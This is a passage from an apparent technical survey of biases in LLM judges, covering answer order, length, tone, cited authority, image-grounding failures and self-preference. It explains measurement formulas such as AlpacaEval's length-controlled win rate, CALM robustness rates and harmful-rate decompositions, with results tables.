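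| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

On *JudgeBench*, each newer OpenAI or Claude Sonnet model flipped much less often than its predecessor. Results on MT-Bench were mixed, and both newer OpenAI models did slightly worse than the older ones. The researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might behave differently in normal use.

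Qwen 3 8B had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench, but it was also the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when given the same prompt again.

Norman and colleagues also report each judge's lean, which is how far the first slot's win rate is from 50%. This measure is harder to interpret. Without ties, the lean can't exceed half the flip rate, yet for Qwen 3 8B the lean and the flip rate are both about 0.19. Ties may explain this, since a judge that calls many ties will choose the first slot less than half the time even if it has no position bias.

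Comparisons between studies exaggerate how much position bias has fallen. Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50% in earlier work and report averages of 9.9% and 17.3% in their own two tests. But Llama 3.3 70B was inconsistent on 20% of Shi's MT-Bench pairs and only 7.7% of Norman's. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the test. One likely reason is that Shi's judges had to pick a winner on MT-Bench, while the benchmark's usual format allows ties.

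Other recent tests show that position bias is still large for some judges and tasks:

- On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.
- For translations, *FiRE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's consistency was 71.5% when it judged fluency but 51.5% when it judged consistency of style. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 81% and 71%.
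- Across several languages, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were consistent in 64.8% of comparisons on average. They picked the first slot both times in 15% and the second in 4.2%. English had one of the lower consistency rates, at 60.3%, and Urdu the highest, at 73.4%.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports the most lopsided recent result. On pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the counts were 68 and 38. Yet in Norman's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, so a good result on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another task.

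*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) reports very low position bias for five judges, at most 0.04, using pairs of identical answers. This is an easy test because a judge can notice that the answers match and call a tie. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a DeepSeek judge called a tie in 95.8% of such comparisons and a Qwen judge in 99.6%, but both still leaned toward the answer shown second when the answers differed.

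Position bias has shrunk in the strongest judges, at least on standard English benchmarks, where the best now change only 2% to 4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. It remains common in the small, cheap models that evaluators often choose for large jobs.

### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to run the swap test on every pair and use both verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent pairs as ties, while Wang and colleagues averaged the scores each answer received in the two slots. Either method doubles the number of calls to the judge. Assigning the order at random and judging each pair once avoids the extra calls. Over many pairs, this spreads the advantage of the favored slot evenly between the models, but the individual verdicts remain as biased as before.

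Judging both orders seems a better use of money than repeating one order. Wang and colleagues compared six judgments in one order with three in each order, at the same cost. Agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. With 80 questions, those gains amount to only about one question for GPT-4 and three for ChatGPT.

*The Format is the Filter* shows what the second verdict adds. It converts verdicts into numbers, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better", with 0 for a tie. If q is the judge's preference for an answer and b its preference for the first slot, then:

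v_fwd = q + b

v_rev = −q + b

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the preference q but leaves the position bias b unchanged, so half the difference between the two verdicts gives q and half their sum gives b. If a judge first calls the answer in slot A much better (+2) and then calls a tie after the swap (0), both q and b are 1. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges each had an average b of −0.33, a third of a step toward the second slot. Swapping can't remove biases such as a preference for an answer's length or formatting, because q includes everything that moves with the answer.

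Counting inconsistent pairs as ties also loses information. In the example of 100 pairs, suppose one model wins 45 of the 60 consistent pairs, or 75%. If the other 40 count as half a win each, its overall win rate falls to 65%. Shi and colleagues consider the rule useful in practice but argue that it doesn't reduce the bias. The judge still doesn't pick a consistent winner in those 40 pairs, which tend to be the close comparisons.

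*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) notes that a tie is accurate when people are divided over a pair, but hides a real difference when they agree that one answer is better. The rule treats both cases alike, so *What Proves You Wrong* reports order-sensitive pairs separately instead of averaging them away. It also counts each pair once when calculating uncertainty, since treating the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

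Averaging has a similar drawback, as *DIAL* (2026) proves for judgments expressed as probabilities. Its model gives each answer a score and adds a fixed bonus for the slot. Suppose the score difference alone would give answer X a 73% chance of winning, which is log-odds of 1 (0 means an even chance). If the slot bonus is 2, X has log-odds of 3 in the better slot and −1 in the worse one, or chances of about 95% and 27%. Averaging those chances gives 61%, so X still wins but by a smaller margin. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which recovers the original 73%. This works only if the slot bonus is the same for every pair, and Shi's finding that position bias varies by task suggests that it often isn't.

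### Longer lists and single answers

Two answers have two possible orders, three have six and five have 120, so judging every order soon takes too many calls. Shi and colleagues made only three calls for each list of three, placing each answer once in each position. Consistency on MT-Bench fell from 82% for pairs to 67% for lists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 76% to 68% with GPT-4o, and from 70% to 34% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this drop is expected by chance, because a judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but would pick the same answer from all three versions of a list only one time in nine.

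Position bias also depends on how the judge ranks the list. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most bias when judges ranked a list directly and the least when they completed an intermediate step first. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) has the judge assess the same list in several orders and combines the results. It reports that this method is better at selecting factually correct answers with two commercial models, but each extra order requires another call to the judge.

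Randomizing the order takes less compute and may be enough for a ranking based on many lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that in 15,000 rankings of five answers by five LLM judges, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, depending on its position in the list. Without bias, it would be 20% in every position. Individual judges could still have larger biases, because opposite biases cancel out in the pooled figures.

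Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, and often several criteria, can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this form of position bias in six open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. Its remedy is to rotate the list of scores so that each score appears equally often in each place. For a five-point scale, this takes ten judgments of the same answer, compared with two for judging a pair in both orders.

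## Length, formatting and other surface cues

Length, formatting and tone are harder to test than answer order, because researchers have to rewrite an answer to vary them and may change its quality.

### Longer answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges with answers that were longer but contained nothing new. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that included a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so random choice can't explain the failures.

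The repetitive-list test is small, but its result is easy to interpret because hardly anyone would say that repetition improves an answer. But few real answers repeat themselves this way. A model that writes long answers usually adds something, if only another example, and the test doesn't show how a judge would treat that.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied length bias on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to its answer being better. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers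 could game it by making their models' answers longer.

A single sentence in the prompt could greatly change a model's score. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information lowered its win rate to 22.9%.

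### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Their correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of an outcome. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

P(m wins) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less. The formula adds up three terms:

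- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- φ · tanh(d / s) is the effect of length. Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x accounts for the instruction, since the baseline may be much better at some tasks than at others. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline.

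Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's actual verdicts. They then set the difference in length to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the remaining probability over all the instructions:

Win rate at equal length = 100 · average of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Suppose that the quality and instruction terms add up to −0.4 for one instruction, and that φ is 1. Without the length term, the model's predicted chance of winning is about 40%. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, which raises the chance to about 59% and makes the model the likely winner only because it wrote more. At two standard deviations, the chance is about 64%.

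The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, lack these properties. The researchers estimate each instruction's difficulty once, from all the models together, and fit the remaining terms for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the old scores.

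The correction made it much harder to raise the scores by writing more. The table shows the raw win rate for each prompt in percent, followed by the corrected one.

| Model | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (same model as the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
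| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

On the raw scores, Claude 2.1 could overtake Mixtral's ordinary answers just by adding detail. The length correction removed nearly all of the prompt's effect for Mixtral but much less for GPT-4, whose detailed version still scored 12 points higher than its concise one. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether GPT-4's concise answers left out something useful or the formula misses part of the effect of length.

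The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with human voters, with a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.98 across 38 models, compared with 0.94 for the raw ranking. This gain is uncertain, because the researchers' significance test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chatbot Arena's voters may also be biased, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. But if the voters had liked long answers as much as the GPT-4 Turbo judge did, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. The rise suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than theirs.

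Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, gained most from the length correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average little more than half as long as the baseline's, moved up 20 places. Several open models that wrote more than the baseline dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with some open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, since their developers were likely to target AlpacaEval.

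### When a longer answer is better

Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects is usually better served by an answer that lists six than by one that lists two, so a judge can be right to prefer a longer answer. For this reason, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the win rate into two parts: desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. In its experiments, length affected evaluations by changing the information mass.

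That can't be the whole explanation, at least for the older judges. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the padded lists contained no extra information, yet two of the three judges preferred them almost every time.

Testing a judge on padded and truncated answers helps to separate the effects of length and completeness. Padding adds words but no information, so a fair judge shouldn't raise its score. Truncation removes information, so the score should usually fall. A judge that marks down truncated answers and ignores padding is responding to the content, but one that also rewards padding has a length bias.

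Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction on truncated answers. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge gave this set a raw win rate of only 3.7%, but the basic regression attributed the losses to the answers' length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The researchers then added a penalty so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

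The regression uses only the length of an answer and can't tell whether a short one lost because it was short or because it was incomplete. Two alternatives have related problems:

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 0 |
| Regression with penalty | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Win rate divided by a function of the length difference | 0.96 | 3.6 |
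| Average of the win rates on longer and on shorter answers | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The last method does badly because it needs enough answers that are longer than the baseline's and enough that are shorter. If only a handful of a model's answers are longer, those few determine half the score.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* applies a similar idea to reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It estimates the length bias from the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracts it. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, by an average of 3.11. But if longer answers are better on average, the subtraction also removes some of the reward they deserve.

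Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Dubois and colleagues point out that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a company choosing a model for customer support may also care that one model takes three paragraphs to give an answer that another gives in one.

### CALM and its twelve biases

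The regression could include other features, such as whether an answer contains a list, but only if the evaluator thinks of them. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead altered the answers or the judge's instructions and recorded how often the verdict changed. The surveys rely on their framework, CALM, for many of their entries. They tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B as judges.

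For nine of the twelve biases, the researchers counted how often a judge kept its verdict after the change. The table's last column gives the results for the least and most robust of the six judges.

| Bias | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Order of the answers | 56.6% (ChatGPT) to 83.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Verbosity | Length of the weaker answer | 88.4% (Qwen2) to 97.7% (GPT-4o) |
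| Sentiment | Tone of one answer: cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | 65.1% (Qwen2) to 80.4% (ChatGPT) |
| Authority | Invented book reference, quotation or web address in an answer | 66.2% (ChatGPT) to 86.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Bandwagon | Claim in the instructions that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer | 61.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 79.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Compassion fade | Names of the models that wrote the answers | 83.5% (GLM-4) to 87.7% (Qwen2) |
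| Distraction | Irrelevant remark in the instructions about one assistant | 71.3% (ChatGPT) to 87.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Diversity | Statement in the instructions about an author's identity, such as being a refugee | 67.9% (ChatGPT) to 91.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Fallacy oversight | Scrambled logic in the better answer | 91.7% (ChatGPT) to 98.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), counting changed verdicts |

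Fallacy oversight is the exception in the last column. A good judge should reject an answer once its logic is broken, so the researchers counted a changed verdict as correct in that test.

The other three biases are measured differently. The chain-of-thought test compares a judge's accuracy with and without an instruction to solve the question first. The instruction made all six judges more accurate, by between about 1% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 7% (GLM-4), so it seems odd to call this a bias. The test for refinement-aware bias compares the scores a revised answer gets with and without its revision history. Including the history raised the average scores of four judges by 1% to 2% and lowered those of GPT-4o and ChatGPT by about 3% and 5%. Self-enhancement, the twelfth bias, depends on which model wrote the answer, so there is no surface cue to add or remove.

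Ye and colleagues illustrate refinement-aware bias with an example in which GPT-4o scores a revised answer 7 without the refinement history and 8 with it. The example is misleading about GPT-4o, because seeing the history lowered its scores on average.

### How CALM tries to keep quality fixed

Ye and colleagues used 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets to test whether verbosity, sentiment and fallacies biased judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one to each question, then rewrote one of them according to instructions. For the verbosity test, the researchers told it to lengthen only the weaker answer, without going beyond the scope of the original, so a judge that switched to the longer version had probably made a mistake. The other pairwise tests used up to 439 pairs from datasets of preferred and rejected answers.

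The main measure is the robustness rate:

RR = pairs with the same verdict before and after the change / all pairs

Ye and colleagues ran the judges with some randomness, so a judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. To measure this, they repeated the unaltered prompt and calculated a consistency rate (CR) in the same way as the robustness rate (RR). CR was at least 97% on the factual questions, but between 85.6% and 92.5% on the preference pairs. If RR is 85% on the preference pairs, most of the changed verdicts may therefore be due to randomness, and CR − RR is a better measure of the bias than RR alone.

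For GPT-4 Turbo, this difference removes several apparent biases. Its verdicts stayed the same in 85.8% of pairs when the models' names were visible and in 85.6% when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Invented citations changed 1 percentage point more of its verdicts than repetition did, and statements about identity changed 0.1 points more. For ChatGPT, the same two increases were 24.4 and 22.7 points. Names had little effect on any of the judges, with differences of at most 5.7 points.

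### Tone, authority and majority opinion

Tone had the largest effect, and the averages in the table understate it. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in an angry tone, GPT-4o kept its original verdict in only 24.3% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.6%. When the weaker answer was angry instead, they kept their verdicts in 98.7% and 97.3% of cases. Sad and fearful answers produced similar results, while a cheerful tone had less effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that LLM judges tend to prefer unemotional answers.

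ChatGPT, probably the weakest of the six models, was the least affected by emotional tone. It kept its verdict in at least 63.9% of cases for every emotion, but did worst on several other tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust judge on most of those tests, but it was the most influenced by claims about majority opinion, where its robustness rate was 30.5 points below its consistency rate. The judge with the best average is therefore the wrong choice if it handles the biases that matter for a particular job badly.

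The size of the claimed majority made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 56.3% of its verdicts when its instructions included a claim that 60% of people preferred one answer, and 62.7% when the figure was 90%. A larger majority should have changed more verdicts if the model had treated the claim as evidence of quality, so it seems to have responded to the presence of the claim and not to the number.

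The tests for bandwagon bias, distraction and diversity also put their claims in the judge's instructions, which the evaluator writes. An evaluator can avoid these problems by leaving such statements out, and a judge that gives some weight to what its instructions say about the answers isn't obviously wrong. Authority bias is more troubling in practice because the citation is part of the answer, and language models sometimes invent references unprompted. For every judge, invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because addresses are short and familiar to the models.

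The judges were swayed even by cues they could recognize. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for bias in the judging material. GPT-4 Turbo identified every claim about majority opinion and Claude identified 92% of them, yet these claims changed many of their verdicts when they acted as judges. Both models identified broken logic only about half the time.

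CALM has no test for formatting, such as headings, bold type or lists. This is a serious gap, because formatting affected verdicts more than the order of the answers did in Soumik's 2026 tests. The judges in CALM are also two years old. Newer ones may do better, though *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* still found severe biases in most of the judges it tested in 2026.

### An answer rewritten in anger

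An example from Ye and colleagues shows how such a test works and why its results can be hard to interpret. The question is whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers are "no", which is correct. Answer A explains the alphabetical order of dictionaries formally, while answer B uses slang and compares guide words to signposts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred A because its explanation was clearer.

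GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote A in an angry tone, keeping the same argument but adding that this was common sense and "not rocket science". Claude now chose B. It still called A "more direct and technically precise", but noted that the confrontational tone might put some users off.

CALM counts this as a failure because the content of A hasn't changed. But rudeness makes an answer worse for most people. The judge's prompt included helpfulness as a criterion, and a human rater might well have switched to B for the same reason. The verdict counts as biased only if the evaluator cares only about correctness.

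The judge also missed a mistake that both answers shared. Answer A's stated reason is that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, and Answer B makes the same point by comparing the word to a friend who arrives late. "Laughter" actually comes before both guide words. Claude called the explanations accurate each time and changed its verdict because of tone.

### When one change brings others

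Gu and colleagues' warning about confounding applies to most tests that alter an answer, since the change may also affect the answer's quality. Zheng and colleagues had already met this problem in 2023, when they couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Ye and colleagues tried to address this by having five people with expertise in language processing check the rewritten answers. The raters judged that all the lengthened answers had become longer and that 92.8% had gained no other bias. The remaining 7.2% had an unintended change, and the bias under test was about as small. Lengthening the weaker answer changed between 2 and 11 percentage points more verdicts than repetition did, depending on the judge. The raters also checked whether the essential information was still there, which is different from checking whether the answer had become better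 or worse overall. The published results of these checks cover length, logic and tone, but not the invented citations.

Another problem with the bandwagon bias example is that the judge gave more accurate reasons for its second verdict than for its first. GPT-4 Turbo compared two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread and at first preferred A, praising it for mentioning the aroma and the use of butter or oil, which only B mentioned. Once the instructions said that 70% of people preferred B, the judge chose B and correctly credited it with those details. Ye and colleagues regard this as a successful attack on a correct judgment because their dataset lists A as the better answer.

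In the example for authority bias, ChatGPT changed its verdict after the researchers added an invented web address to an answer about world poverty. In its explanation, ChatGPT praised the answer for citing World Bank statistics, which were already there before the address was added. The address may have made the judge focus more on them. Or the reversal may have been chance, since ChatGPT reversed about 9% of its verdicts on these pairs when nothing had changed.

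Single examples can't settle such questions, and comparing RR with CR accounts only for chance. It would be more useful to show people the same altered pairs. If they switch their preference as often as the judge does, the alteration probably affected the quality of the answer, or else people share the bias. If only the judge switches, the case for bias is much stronger.

The robustness rate also does not account for the direction of a bias. Because CALM lengthens the weaker answer, a judge that is biased against long answers will keep choosing the better one and look perfectly robust. Such judges probably exist, since Soumik found that the direction of length bias differs between models. Lengthening each of the two answers in turn would reveal a preference for longer or shorter answers.

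These cues also matter when nobody is running a test, because anyone who knows a judge's preferences can try to exploit them.

### Judges that read images

Some judges evaluate answers about pictures, such as a caption or the reading of a chart. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models in this role on 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks. Its tests mostly avoid the confounding problem because they change the question or the image and leave the answer unchanged. A judge that still gives a high score without the image must be relying on how the answer reads.

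There are nine tests. In five of them, the judge should lower its score:

- a black image replaces the picture;
- an empty text replaces the question;
- both are missing;
- the question belongs to another sample;
- the image belongs to another sample.

In the other four, the score should stay the same. The researchers add a detailed caption to the question, put an unrelated image into a text-only task, change how the image looks, or write words from the question onto it.

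For the first group, Lee and colleagues measure bias-deviation. If y is the original score on a scale from 1 to 10 and ŷ is the score after the change, then:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

An answer that falls from 9 to 1 has a BD of 1, and one that falls from 9 to 8 has a BD of 1/8, or 0.125. Higher is better. For the second group, they use bias-conformity, where S is the top of the scale:

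BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

Here an unchanged score gives 1, and a fall from 9 to 7 gives 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Both measures are needed because a judge that changed its scores at random could do fairly well on BD, and one that gave every answer an 8 would have a perfect BC.

The table gives BD for four of the tests and the average over all nine. The judges all date from 2025, and all but the Qwen model used built-in reasoning.

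| Judge | No image | No question | Neither | Wrong image | Average of nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.535 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.566 |

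GPT-5.1's BD of 0.2 is surprisingly low for such a capable model. It means that an answer that had scored 9 would typically lose only about a point and a half when both the question and the image were missing. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 1.0 when the question came from another sample, so it could evidently tell when an answer didn't fit the question, but it often failed to check the answer against the image.

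The test that leaves out the question is harder to interpret. A judge can often guess the question from the answer and the image, and an accurate description of a picture may deserve a good score even if nobody asked for it. So Gemini 3 Pro's low result of 0.278 on this test is less worrying than GPT-5.1's results without the image.

Turning on built-in reasoning raised the average from 0.815 to 0.858 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.670 to 0.747 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It also made Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive to an unrelated image in a text-only task, where BC rose from 0.814 to 0.925. But the separately released reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.655, compared with 0.738 for the ordinary version.

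## Self-preference for a judge's own and related models' output

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, since they may be better than the alternatives. Researchers have three main measures of self-preference, and the first ignores quality altogether:

- The raw win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer.
- The excess win rate is the raw win rate minus the share of pairs in which people choose that answer. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison in 2023.
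- The accuracy gap is the difference between the judge's agreement with gold labels when its own answer was better and its agreement when the other answer was better.

Suppose that people prefer the judge's own answer in 100 pairs and the other model's answer in another 100. The judge agrees with them on 90 of the first 100 pairs and 70 of the second 100, so the accuracy gap is 20 points. It chooses its own answer 120 times, 90 times when people agree and 30 times when they don't. Now suppose that the judge writes better answers, so that people prefer them in 160 of the 200 pairs, but it makes mistakes at the same rates.

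| Measure | People prefer the judge's answer in 100 of 200 pairs | People prefer it in 160 of 200 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw win rate | 60% | 78% |
| Excess win rate | +10 points | −2 points |
| Accuracy gap | 20 points | 20 points |

Only the accuracy gap stays the same. The raw win rate rises although the judge is no more biased than before. The excess win rate turns negative because the judge can now wrongly reject its own output in 16 pairs but wrongly prefer it in only 12.

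Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that explains the difference:

Excess win rate = (1 − A) × H − A × (1 − L)

A is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, and L is how often the judge chooses it in those pairs. H is how often the judge chooses its own answer when the other one is better. The first case gives 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the second gives 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02. The accuracy gap is L − (1 − H). Recent studies concentrate on H, the harmful rate, because it counts only the cases in which the judge wrongly chooses its own answer.

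The harmful rate and the accuracy gap both require a gold label for every pair, and these labels are expensive to get for open-ended questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies such questions and uses the majority verdict of three other LLMs as the gold label. This is cheap, but those models may have their own biases.

Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges put an answer third on average and its author puts it first, the difference is 2. A model therefore doesn't look biased just because it writes excellent answers, but it can look biased if it ranks its own poor answers higher than the outside judges do. However, this measure treats any taste the outside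 judges share as a sign of quality.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. They used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), all of which have checkable answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

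Models that did better at a task also judged it more accurately (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tests) and chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82). To measure how often this preference was justified, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the models chose their own answers to mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was right 95.2% of the time. On the other two tests, both models were right between 81% and 89% of the time.

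These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the statistic goes up when a model gets better at answering questions, even if it gets no better at judging answers. For example, a judge whose own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs would be right 95% of the time if it always chose its own answer without reading either one.

The harmful rate doesn't have this problem, and it was generally higher for stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more confident in their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

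A higher harmful rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because strong models are wrong less often. If a strong judge has the wrong answer in 10 of 100 pairs and a harmful rate of 86%, it wrongly favours itself about nine times. A weak judge that has the wrong answer in 40 of 100 pairs and a harmful rate of 50% does so 20 times. Self-preference in a strong judge is still a concern on the hardest questions, where the judge is most likely to be wrong and its verdicts are hardest to check.

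Chen and colleagues also found that every judge had a lower harmful rate on MATH500 and MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. But this training also changed the models in other ways, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Wrong answers to hard questions

A hard question can produce a high harmful rate without any self-preference. If a judge gave a wrong answer, it probably finds the question difficult, and it may then misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's:

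1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer.
2. Find another model's answer to the same question that is also worse than the reference.
3. Have the judge compare each of the two inferior answers with the reference.
4. Subtract the probability of a vote for the other model's answer from the probability of a vote for the judge's own.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. It would therefore probably have given its own wrong answers about 34% even if another model had written them.

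Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons, recreating four earlier studies with judges such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. In about half of the experiments, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Test | Probability given to its own inferior answers | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
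| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

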